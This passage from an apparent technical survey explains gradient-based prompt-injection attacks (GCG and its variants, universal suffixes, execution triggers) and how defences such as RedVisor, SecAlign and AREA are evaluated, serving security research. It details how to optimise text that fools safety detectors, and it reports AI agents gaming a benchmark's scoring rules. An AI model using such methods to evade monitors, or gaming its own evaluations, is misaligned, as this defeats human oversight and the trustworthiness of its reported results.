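| Five handwritten types | Nothing | No | No | 0–4%, 0–7%, 0–5% |
| GCG on the base model | The target string | No | Yes, but without the analysis in context | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| GCG on the inspection phase | The "No injection detected" verdict | Yes | No | 5%, 7%, 4% |

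The paper's threat model gives the attacker full access to the system, but none of these attacks was optimised through the adapter and both phases together. The attack on the base model used no knowledge of the adapter. The attack on the inspection phase used the adapter's gradients, but its loss had no term for whether the model would then obey the injection.

The paper also omits the attack budget, including the suffix length and the number of steps, candidates and restarts. The results suggest that the search was weak. On the undefended Llama model, GCG reached 68%, while a handwritten attack that imitates several turns of conversation reached 73%. The gap was wider on the question-answering benchmark, at 42% against 63%. An optimised attack should normally beat a fixed template on a model with no defence. The target may have made the search harder, since the handwritten attacks asked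 for a long random identifier instead of a single word like "Hacked".

The 0% result shows that suffixes optimised without the analysis did not transfer once it was present. Liu and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the reasoning phase creates an "air gap" against optimised suffixes. In computer security, an air gap means that a machine has no network connection to the outside, and RedVisor has no comparable separation. The injected text stays in the context while the base model answers, and the analysis may repeat parts of it.

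The same table compares RedVisor with StruQ and SecAlign, whose Llama versions had ASRs of 51% and 44% under GCG. This comparison may be unfair because RedVisor's suffixes were optimised without taking its adapter into account. StruQ and SecAlign change the weights of the model that answers, so a suffix optimised on that model would account for their defences. However, the description of the attack does not make clear which weights the search used for StruQ and SecAlign.

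The inspection-phase attack seems to have mostly failed to evade detection. A score for how well the analysis matched the injected text, where 1 is a perfect match, fell only from 0.94 to 0.82 on Llama. The paper argues that the attack's ASR is low because the changes needed to evade detection garble the injection, so that it no longer works. But if the whole fall in the score came from cases in which the analysis flagged nothing, the adapter missed about 13% of the injections, and the overall ASR of 5% could mean that more than a third of the missed injections succeeded. This calculation is rough, and the paper does not report how often the model wrote the false verdict, but the figures do not show that undetected injections are harmless.

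A stronger test would optimise for evading detection and for a successful injection together. *BASIS* (2026), a defence that uses a small detector on the model's attention, includes such a test. Its GCG attack minimises a combination of the target string's loss and the detector's score, so a suffix that evades detection but ruins the injection does poorly. A combined attack on RedVisor is more difficult because its inspection phase produces text rather than a numerical score that can easily be added to a loss.

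### Why generated reasoning complicates gradients

The software chooses each token of the model's analysis from a list of candidates with probabilities, and that choice is not differentiable. Suppose the analysis can begin with "No", which has a probability of 0.40, or with the label of a suspicious sentence, which has a probability of 0.60, and the software picks the more probable token. If a small change to the injected text raises the probability of "No" to 0.45, the software still picks the label and the analysis stays the same. Once the probability of "No" passes 0.50, the software picks "No" instead, and everything written afterwards may change.

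A gradient measures the effect of very small changes, which almost always leave the analysis the same. When the analysis does change, it jumps suddenly, and the jump has no gradient. The attacker can still compute the injected text's direct effect on the answer, because the base model reads that text in both phases, but the gradient omits the text's indirect effect through the analysis.

Long analyses also make the search slower. When the attacker knows the string they want, the model can compute the probability of all its tokens in one pass. But to find out what analysis a new text will produce, the attacker has to have the model generate it token by token. With 50 tokens of analysis for each of the 256,000 candidates in a standard GCG run, the search takes 12.8 million generation steps for a single test case.

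A tester can avoid the break in the gradient by choosing the analysis in advance. The loss then combines the probability that the model writes this analysis with the probability that it produces the target string after reading it. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, the attack succeeds by this route with probability 0.3. Both probabilities are differentiable because the analysis tokens are fixed. The method ignores other analyses that might lead to success, so its result is a lower bound on the injected text's chance of working. The tester can also run the complete system on many candidates and keep the ones that do best, a step that needs no gradients.

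Generated reasoning therefore makes a gradient attack more expensive and less direct, but does not rule one out.

### What a secret adapter could protect

If the adapter is kept private, an attacker can't compute exact gradients, run unlimited private tests or reduce the strength of the defence. This is a real advantage against someone who plants text on a web page and never sees how the victim's assistant responds.

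An adapter also resembles a cryptographic key more than full model weights do, because it is small and a company can replace it without replacing the base model. Chen and colleagues report in the Meta-SecAlign paper that the smaller adapter trains in less than half an hour on eight high-end processors, and the larger one in seven hours. A company could therefore put a new adapter in place on the day it discovered a leak.

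But unlike a leaked key, a leaked adapter may still be useful to an attacker after it is replaced. Two adapters trained by the same method on similar data may share weaknesses, so a text optimised on the leaked one might work on its successor. *Prompt-Injection Defense Adapters*, published by the Hugging Face user leinha, could be used to test this. It contains adapters imitating StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy, each trained three times from different random starting points on the same Llama model. If texts optimised on one adapter usually worked on the other two for the same defence, replacing a leaked adapter would provide little protection.

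An attacker may not need to steal the adapter. The training methods for SecAlign and RedVisor are public and use a public collection of instructions, so an attacker can train a substitute and optimise attacks against it. Querying the defended model may make the substitute more accurate. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes copying the function of LoRA adapters with a limited number of queries, using synthetic images as inputs. The experiments used vision models, so they show that such copying is possible in principle, but not that it would work on a prompt-injection defence.

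Keeping the adapter private also doesn't protect against attacks that need only the model's replies. A company can measure how much its defence depends on that secrecy by testing the defended model twice, once against an attacker who has only the base model and once against an attacker who also has the adapter. If the attack success rates were 2% and 40%, the 2% would hold only as long as the adapter stayed private and nobody trained a good substitute for it.

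## How gradients choose the injected text

An attacker who has the complete defended model, including any adapter, can compute the loss of any injected text in private. The difficulty is finding a text whose loss is low. The attacker leaves the system prompt, the user's request, the data and the injected instruction as they are, and varies the tokens at a few positions, usually right after the injected instruction. If x is the whole input and y₁, …, y_m are the tokens of the target string, the attacker wants the smallest possible value of

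L(x) = −Σ log P(y_j | x, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

where the sum runs over the m target tokens. A term is close to zero only if the model is almost certain of that token, so one unlikely token is enough to spoil the attack. A token with probability 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, however likely the others are.

Trying every text is impossible. With 25 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁵ = 10¹²⁵ possible texts. A computer that had tested a billion texts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. (Pandya and colleagues give the total as 2⁴⁵⁰, but it is about 2⁴¹⁵. The difference has no practical importance.)

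GCG uses the gradient only to suggest replacement tokens. The attacker cannot follow the gradient downhill in small steps, because replacing a token is a large step.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced the search to a series of single-token replacements. With 20 positions and 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each step has 2 million possible replacements. Running the model on all of them would take far too long, but one gradient calculation roughly estimates the effect of every one.

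GCG starts from an arbitrary 20-token text and repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Run the model on the current text and compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 positions.
2. For every position and every token in the vocabulary, estimate how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best estimates. This gives 5,120 candidates.
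4. Draw 512 candidates at random, choosing a position first and then one of its 256 tokens.
5. Run the model on each of the 512 texts, compute the exact loss, and keep the text with the lowest.

The estimate in step 2 is

predicted change = g · (e_new − e_old)

where g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position, and e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate because it assumes that the loss keeps changing at its present rate all the way to the new token.

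The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

The 256,000 exact tests in a full run account for nearly all the computation. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents searched for better attack algorithms, estimates that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and that the backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes four. Computing the gradient at each step therefore takes as many operations as three forward passes, compared with 512 for the exact tests. If the input and target together have 100 tokens, a full run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

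### A toy example

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, x and y, and the attacker is changing a single token. The loss is (x − 1)² + (y − 2)², which is lowest at (1, 2), but the vocabulary has no token there. The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, −4). The vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

| Replacement | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
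|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | −18 | −13 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −4 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient ranks (3, 3) first, with a predicted loss of −13, which is impossible because this loss is never negative. The true loss there is 5, the same as before. The loss falls at first on the way to (3, 3) and then rises again, but the first-order estimate extends the initial slope all the way. An attacker who took the top-ranked token would gain nothing. GCG computes the true loss for the shortlisted tokens and finds that (1, 1) lowers it to 1.

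The ranking therefore has to put some useful replacements on the shortlist, but it does not have to rank the best one first. Exact testing covers only the shortlist, so it cannot find a useful replacement if the shortlist contains none.

Every other token in this vocabulary has a higher loss than (1, 1). The published algorithm compares candidates only with one another, not with the current text, so it could move next to (0, 1) and raise the loss from 1 to 2. Such moves can help the search escape a dead end, but the final text may not have the lowest loss. Pandya and colleagues save the text from every step and return the best one.

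### From classifiers to prompt injection

*HotFlip* (2017) used the estimate in step 2 to fool a classifier that reads text one character at a time. The attack aims to raise the loss on the correct label, not lower the loss on a target. HotFlip represents each change as a list of numbers, with −1 for the old character and +1 for the new one, and multiplies the list by the gradient. After scoring the single changes, it looks for a set that works well together using beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends each one, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020).

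According to *OutFlip* (2021), HotFlip replaces a whole word only with one that has a similar meaning and is the same part of speech, so that the correct label doesn't change. Injected text has no correct label to preserve, so a prompt-injection attacker can ignore these restrictions and choose from the whole vocabulary.

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find universal triggers, short strings that caused errors when added to many different inputs. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used a similar search for a harmless purpose, looking for trigger tokens that would draw out what the language models BERT and RoBERTa had learned about tasks such as sentiment analysis and recalling facts. At each step it compared candidates on a separate batch of data and kept the best.

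GCG is a small modification of AutoPrompt. At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and considers replacements only there, while GCG considers replacements at every position. If the injected text has 20 tokens and each position has a shortlist of 256 replacements, AutoPrompt has at most 256 different replacements to test at a step, and GCG has 5,120. Zou and colleagues ran both methods with 20 tokens for 500 steps, testing 512 candidates per step, to try to make each model reproduce each of 100 harmful strings exactly. On Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded for 57% and AutoPrompt for 3%.

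The main experiments were jailbreaks, which need a different kind of target string. A jailbreaker usually cannot write out the whole harmful reply in advance, so Zou and colleagues used the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Once a model has begun this way, it tends to continue. They avoided using "Sure" alone as the target because the optimised text might then make the model drop the original request, for example by asking for a joke, and the model would say "Sure" and tell one instead.

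In a prompt injection, the attacker often wants only to make the model drop the original request. An attacker who wants a fixed reply such as "Hacked" can use the entire reply as the optimisation target.

### One suffix for many prompts

An attacker who does not know the user's request can collect plausible requests and minimise the total loss over all of them. Suppose candidate A has a loss of 0.2 on one request and 4.0 on another, and candidate B has losses of 1.0 and 1.2. A usually works on the first request and almost never on the second, while B has roughly a one-in-three chance on each. The totals are 4.2 and 2.2, so the search keeps B, although A is much better for an attacker who knows the user will make the first request.

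Zou and colleagues built this into GCG by adding up the gradients from all the prompts to make the shortlist, and adding up the losses to choose the best candidate from it. They first scale each prompt's gradient to the same length so that no prompt dominates the shortlist. They found that it works better to start with one prompt and add another only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. Each candidate needs one evaluation per prompt, so a standard run with ten prompts in use throughout would take 2.56 million evaluations instead of 256,000.

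"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" describes optimising one suffix on 25 harmful requests and testing it on 100 others. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, almost the same as on the original 25. When suffixes optimised on several models were tried on other models, the success rate rose during the first half of the optimisation run and then fell, even though the loss on the original models kept decreasing. The suffix with the lowest loss is therefore not necessarily the best one to use on a model the attacker does not have.

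*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a GCG suffix optimised on one request and one model can work across many requests. That finding concerns jailbreaks, where the same refusal behaviour blocks every harmful request, so a suffix that weakens it may help with all of them. It may not carry over to prompt injection, because an injection has to displace a different user task each time.

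Two papers from March 2024 applied universal optimisation to prompt injection. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, summed the loss over pairs of user instructions and data. Their attack used only five training examples, but its injected text was 150 tokens long, over seven times the usual length in later tests.

They also showed how to write a target string when the desired reply depends on the user's request. If the attacker wants the same reply every time, the target is that reply followed by the token that ends the model's turn, to keep the model from adding anything. If the attacker wants a fixed message before a normal answer, the target is the message followed by a phrase that introduces the answer and quotes the user's instruction. If the attacker wants the message included in a reply about the user's topic,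 the target starts with a false statement about the user's instruction and stops at "because", so that the model supplies the explanation. In the last two cases, the target string differs for each training example, but the injected text stays the same.

Liu and colleagues found that GCG converged slowly on this harder problem, so they added momentum, which combines each new gradient with those from earlier steps to smooth out changes between steps. If a token's gradient entry was −3 at the last step and is −1 now, the combined value is −4, which may keep the token on the shortlist when the latest gradient alone would have dropped it.

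The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,400 inputs from seven tasks. When the attack aimed to force a fixed reply, momentum raised the average attack success rate only from 79% to 81%. When it aimed to insert a fixed message before a normal answer, momentum raised the share of replies containing the attacker's keyword from 21% to 37%. The fixed-reply attack reached 96% on hate-speech detection but 36% on summarisation, whose instruction was not among the training examples. An attack that averages 81% can therefore be much weaker on a task the attacker did not anticipate.

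The handwritten attacks in the same experiment scored zero on every task and every goal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their use of malicious goals, such as sending the user to a fraudulent website, whereas earlier tests used harmless ones. For fixed replies they also required an exact match, so a handwritten injection can fail because the model adds one polite sentence. This rule favours an optimised attack, which is optimised to produce the exact reply, including its end.

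The text from Liu and colleagues works for one attacker goal across many users. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) looked for tokens that an attacker could wrap around any injected instruction. They call the instruction the payload and the surrounding tokens the execution trigger. Ideally, the model would respond to a document containing the wrapped payload exactly as if the payload were its only input. In one example, the trigger has 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it.

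The attacker in Neural Exec has the model's weights but knows neither the user's task nor how the application will combine its inputs. Pasquini and colleagues also optimised triggers to survive document processing in search-based assistants, which includes splitting documents into chunks and passing only the most relevant ones to the model. They report a success rate of about 95% on Llama-3 and two- to fivefold improvements over handwritten triggers. Once a trigger has been optimised, the attacker can reuse it with a different instruction without repeating the optimisation.

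*OET* (Pan, Liu and Xiao, 2025) turned this procedure into a testing toolkit that optimises a string on training cases and then tries it on separate test cases. The results varied widely with the type of data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the GCG attack succeeded in 99% of cases on one set of questions and 24% on another. However, Pan and colleagues attacked each case five times and counted any reply containing the words "sql injection" as a success, which could include replies that warned the user about the injected request.

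### Improvements to GCG

Researchers have since changed almost every part of GCG. Many of these changes first appeared in work on jailbreaks, but they apply to any target string.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) first considers how well a replacement token lines up with the downhill direction, and treats distance separately. GCG's estimate combines the two, so a distant token can rank high even if it lies in a poor direction. In the toy example, a token at (10, 0) would have the best predicted change, −20, but a true loss of 85. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the downhill direction, (10, 0) scores 0.45 and (0, 1) scores 0.89, so *TAO-Attack* would rank the distant token last. But (3, 3) and (1, 1) lie in the same direction and both score 0.95, so the search still needs some control over distance, and exact testing, to tell them apart.

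*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a predicted gradient but still tests each candidate exactly. With the standard 512 candidates per step, this can save little arithmetic, because the backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as testing two candidates. It would save proportionally more in a search that tested fewer candidates per step.

A greedy search can also get stuck. Suppose the attacker is choosing between tokens A and B at two positions. The text AA has a loss of 3, AB and BA have a loss of 4, and BB has a loss of 1. Starting from AA, replacing either token raises the loss, so a search that accepts only improvements never reaches BB. Whether a run gets stuck depends partly on its starting text. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) therefore splits its effort across many short GCG runs and continues only from a selection of the texts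 they produce. Getting stuck may also explain why Yang and colleagues gained so little by giving ordinary GCG more steps.

Other work changes where the optimised tokens go. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares putting the whole block of tokens before the request with putting it after. *SlotGCG* (2026) inserts probing tokens throughout the prompt to find the most vulnerable positions, then runs the usual GCG search on tokens placed there. A prompt-injection attacker has fewer positions to choose from because they can only place tokens within the untrusted data.

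Another family of methods makes the choice of token continuous so that ordinary gradient descent can work. Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), stores an adjustable score for every vocabulary token at every position. The Gumbel-softmax formula turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. The attacker adjusts all the scores at once by gradient descent. The weights gradually concentrate on a single token at each position, until the input is close to real text.

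The weakness of this approach is that a blend of tokens can succeed where no real token does. In the toy example, an equal blend of (0, 1) and (3, 3) lies at (1.5, 2) and has a loss of only 0.25, while the two tokens have losses of 2 and 5. If the optimiser converges on the blend, most of the apparent progress disappears when the blend is replaced with either token. Zou and colleagues tested two earlier continuous methods, PEZ and GBDA, the latter of which also used Gumbel-softmax. Neither method produced any exact harmful strings on either model.

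Later continuous methods are much better than earlier ones. *Claudini* compares 33 published optimisers with the same compute budget. Two continuous methods from 2024, PGD and ADC, had almost the same average loss as GCG. ADC starts with a blend of many tokens at each position and gradually pushes each blend towards a single token. The strongest algorithms that an AI agent found in that study were based on ADC.

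### AI agents that search for attack algorithms

The *Claudini* researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the 33 earlier methods and a program for scoring new ones. The agent proposed an optimisation algorithm, implemented it, ran it on a computing cluster, read the score and tried again. It did not write injections itself. The loop mostly ran without supervision, though the researchers chose when to switch models and could step in if the agent cheated or got stuck.

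In the training task, each algorithm had to find 15 tokens that would make a model print 10 randomly chosen tokens, with no other text in the input. The task did not involve prompt injection. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low score should reflect good optimisation rather than a trick suited to one kind of reply. The agent ran 100 experiments, on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B, then Gemma-7B.

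For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard tool for tuning a program's settings, to run 100 trials on each of the 25 best earlier methods. The table shows the average loss on random targets that were not used during the algorithms' development. I-GCG is an improved version of GCG, and claude_v82 is one of the agent's two best algorithms. The agent never used Llama-3-8B during its search.

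| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, usual settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| claude_v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's algorithm has the lowest average, but it did worse than ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B. No single optimiser is best for every model, so a tester who runs only one, even the one with the best average, may miss attacks that another would find. The table also shows that tuning alone improved GCG considerably. Many defence papers report GCG at its usual settings, which understates what it can do.

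The researchers then applied the algorithms to Meta-SecAlign, using 50 AlpacaFarm instructions, a 20-token suffix and the target "Hacked". On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best tuned earlier method had an ASR of 82%, while the best algorithm from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from another agent, Kimi K2.6, both reached 100%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%. Chen and colleagues had measured 47.1% and 20.7% on the two models with standard GCG, using all 208 test cases.

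The algorithms achieved those gains by searching more effectively with the ordinary target loss, without a larger computing budget. The limit for the larger model was 10¹⁸ operations, enough for only about 140 of GCG's usual 500 steps if the input and target had 100 tokens in total. The algorithms also did not need a loss built on the model's attention or a start from earlier checkpoints.

The attacks on Meta-SecAlign reused the algorithm from the unrelated models but generated new injected text, computing gradients through the defended model for each attack. The result therefore does not help an attacker who lacks the adapter. A perfect score on only 50 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of about 94%, and all the cases used the same short target.

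The same approach worked on a detector. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B reasons about whether a message breaks a policy, then gives a verdict. The researchers chose a target string in which the model skips its reasoning and returns a "safe" verdict, so they didn't have to predict the text of a long analysis. On 40 harmful requests not used in development, the best earlier method succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the agent's best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time. A second run of the agent, with no access to the first, produced a very different algorithm that did about as well.

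Most of the agents' progress came from combining and tuning known methods. In claude_v82, the agent combined ADC with another paper's technique for rescaling gradients as they pass through certain layers. The few new ideas were mainly ways to make progress again once the loss had stopped improving, such as randomly replacing some tokens. Starting with the full library of earlier methods helped a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss on Qwen of 0.12 with the library and 2.12 with GCG alone, even though it could search the internet in both cases.

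The agents also exploited the scoring. After running out of real improvements against the detector, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, tried many random starting points and began new runs from the best text of earlier ones. Because the suffix was longer than the random target, GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting text. The researchers excluded these results because they wanted to compare algorithms fairly, and Claude's tricks did not help on new targets. But someone attacking one particular victim can use all of these tricks.

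*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search before its developers call it robust. This is practical for defences with open weights, since the researchers have published their code and the algorithms the search found. A developer who lacks the resources for a new search can at least run those algorithms alongside a tuned version of GCG. A low ASR from GCG at its 2023 settings is no longer good evidence that a model resists gradient attacks.

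## Why a gradient attack can fail against a weak defence

A low attack success rate can mean that the defence is robust, so no text within the attacker's budget can break it, or that a working text exists and the search missed it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built test cases in which they knew a working input existed, and the best text attacks of the time still failed to find it. On Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic replies, the stronger of two attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. They warned against treating such failures as proof of robustness and predicted that better attacks would succeed. GCG appeared the following month and did much better on Vicuna in a different test.

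### Where the search goes wrong

The search may start from a poor text and get stuck, which may explain why extra steps helped ordinary GCG so little against SecAlign. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tests simulated annealing, in which the search sometimes accepts a worse text to escape a dead end. The method was competitive with ordinary GCG, but its results depended strongly on the settings.

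The attacker may also choose the wrong target string. Suppose a defended model nearly always answers the user before doing anything else. The chance that its reply begins with "Hacked" might be 0.1%, while the chance that it answers the user and then prints "Hacked" is 30%. An attacker who searches only for ways to make "Hacked" the first word is solving a much harder problem than necessary. Several versions of GCG change the target. According to *Breadth Beats Depth*, I-GCG rewords it, and GJO no longer requires the reply to follow a fixed pattern.

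Sometimes the loss is a poor measure of success. The GCG attack on RedVisor's inspection phase, for instance, could have minimised its loss perfectly and still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such a loss inconsistent and found the problem in many evaluations of image classifiers. A test may also record a successful attack as a failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that this can happen when a strong attack also fools the language model that judges the replies.

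Some attack budgets are too small to show much about a defence. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) measures robustness with ten rounds of GCG on a ten-token suffix, testing 128 candidates per round. The total is 1,280 candidates, 200 times fewer than the 256,000 in a standard run. Each round changes one token, so ten rounds are only enough to replace each starting token once.

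Errors in the prompt template are harder to spot. A chat application puts markers around each message and adds another to open the model's turn, and the attacker cannot change them. If the test program leaves one out, it optimises the injected text for an input that the victim's model will never receive. The position of the optimised tokens also matters. On a LLaMA chat model, Carlini and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 61% of the time when its tokens came after the question and 2% when they came before it.

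Converting between tokens and text can cause a similar error. The search works with tokens, but the victim's system receives text and splits it into tokens again. If the search chose "in" followed by "side", the victim's model may read the single token "inside". A tester can catch both errors by sending the finished text through the complete system and checking that the loss stays the same. Template errors can also make a defence look too weak, because models such as SecAlign's depend on the delimiters they saw in training.

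### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Gradient masking occurs when gradients are useless to an attacker even though successful attacks exist. Suppose a defence rounds an input x to the nearest whole number n before the model reads it, and the attacker's loss is (n − 3)². At x = 1.2, n is 1 and the loss is 4. Small changes to x leave n at 1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change x. The attack would still succeed at x = 3, where the loss is zero.

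Researchers learned to look for this problem while testing image classifiers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences in 2017 had been tested with an attack designed specifically for them. Many had passed only weak or static tests, and stronger attacks soon broke them, including those that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published that year. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier err, by adjusting how much weight it gives the size of the change relative to the loss.

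Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which took three forms:

- Some defences included a step with no useful gradient, like the rounding above. The researchers ran the step normally but computed the gradient as though it left its input unchanged. In the rounding example this gives 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, which correctly tells the attacker to increase x.
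- Some changed the input at random, so a gradient from one random draw could be misleading. The researchers averaged over many draws. If two draws give gradients of 1 and −3, the average is −1.
- Some passed the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The researchers rewrote the problem in terms of another variable to avoid those rounds.

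These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, and four of the seven classifiers fell to 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients trained their classifiers on attacks. One of them still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute its developers' claims, so some of the robustness reported in this period was real.

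By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but many of the tests were still inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all with existing techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr's team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In the *Claudini* study, AI agents have since automated much of the design of search algorithms, but the researchers still chose the target string for the attack on a detector.

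### What carries over to text

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds successful attacks that gradients miss.
- A larger limit on changes to the image does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on those changes still falls short of 100%.

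Most of these signs are useful for text, but the last one does not apply to prompt injection. An image attacker with no limit on changes can replace the whole picture, so the attack should always succeed. A prompt-injection attacker cannot change the user's request or the delimiters, however long the injected text is. A model could in principle ignore all of the injected text, so an attack success rate that stays low at every length may reflect real robustness.

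Masked gradients also hinder GCG less than they hinder a typical image attack. The image attack follows the gradient, so a zero gradient stops it. GCG still computes exact losses, so with a completely uninformative gradient it becomes a random search, which sometimes succeeds.

A greater difficulty with text is that gradient attacks can be weak even when nothing masks the gradient. Rando and colleagues note that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found worst-case inputs. For jailbreaks, they describe the search over tokens as "close to random search" and say that the best attacks often come from human experts, partly because "harmful" is hard to express as a loss. The loss is easy to define when a prompt injection only has to make the model print a fixed word, but the attacker still has to search over discrete tokens.

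Carlini and colleagues found evidence that the search was the main obstacle. Their text attacks mostly failed on Vicuna, but small changes to pixels easily produced toxic replies from models that accept both images and text. Pixels can change gradually, so the attacker can follow the gradient. A failed gradient attack on text is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed one on images.

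### Gradient-chosen and random replacements

Pandya and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes to GCG in the setting used to evaluate StruQ and SecAlign. They chose 50 random AlpacaFarm items, added the usual request to print "Hacked", and optimised a 20-token suffix with two searches. Both searches started from the same random text and ran for 500 iterations, each time testing 512 single-token replacements and keeping the candidate with the lowest exact loss. They differed only in their shortlists of replacement tokens. The guided search used the 256 tokens that the gradient ranked highest at each position, and the unguided search used 256 random tokens.

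For each item, the researchers subtracted the unguided search's best loss from the guided search's, so a negative difference means the gradient helped. They repeated this with up to five starting texts per item and averaged the results. The mean difference was 0.7 with the fewest runs and −0.2 with the most, while the standard deviation across items fell from 8.4 to 2.5.

A difference of 8.4 in loss changes the probability of the target string by a factor of about 4,400. If each search were run only once on a single item, either could therefore come out far ahead by luck. The two searches did about equally well when averaged over several runs.

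Random search works well if useful replacements are common, even though the vocabulary contains many useless tokens. If 1% of all possible replacements lower the loss, the chance that 512 random candidates include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%. If only one replacement in 10,000 is useful, the chance falls to 5%, and a gradient that could fill the shortlist with better candidates would make a large difference.

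In this experiment, the gradient of the ordinary target loss added little to GCG's search against the defence. Pandya and colleagues suggest that this loss changes too irregularly for the gradient to predict the effect of replacing a token. They do not say which defended model they used or report the same comparison on an undefended one, so it is unclear whether the defence made the gradient less useful or whether it was just as uninformative before. With only 50 items, the data are also compatible with a modest benefit from the gradient, such as a true mean difference of −0.9, which would make the target string about 2.4 times as likely.

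Gradients can still help, despite this experiment's result. The strongest algorithms from the *Claudini* study rely on gradient descent, and they did well against Meta-SecAlign with the same kind of target loss. Pandya and colleagues found that a different loss can also help, using an attack based on the model's attention.

Other papers compare GCG with a much weaker random search. The RandomToken method in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) replaces the whole suffix with random tokens at every iteration until the attack succeeds, so it never builds on a promising suffix. An attack that beats RandomToken is better than guessing, but its advantage may come from keeping good replacements rather than from the gradient. To measure the gradient's contribution, the tester has to change only the shortlist, as Pandya and colleagues did.

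### When the attacker lacks information

An attack can also fail because the attacker optimised it for the wrong input. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt leaking, in which a user tries to make an application reveal its hidden system prompt. The paper's defence, AREA, adds a written instruction not to reveal the prompt, followed by a soft prompt, which is a short series of trained embeddings (eight by default) that need not match any real tokens. The soft prompt is meant to keep the model's attention on the instruction.

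The researchers attacked AREA with GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker had the model's weights and knew the instruction and the method for making the soft prompt, but not the system prompt. The researchers therefore optimised a 20-token suffix using a substitute system prompt from a public collection, then tried it on the real application. GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for how much of the real prompt it revealed. The average score was 8.02 without a defence and 2.39 with AREA. The ready-made attacks in the researchers' benchmark averaged 1.40 against AREA.

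Yang, Zeng and colleagues partly attribute the low score to the difference between the substitute prompt and the real one. That difference cannot explain the whole result, because the attack worked well on the undefended model. But it may matter more with the defence in place, because AREA trains a separate soft prompt for each system prompt, so the attacker lacks both the real system prompt and its matching soft prompt. A GCG run on the real prompt could have separated the defence's effect from that of the missing information, but the paper reports none.

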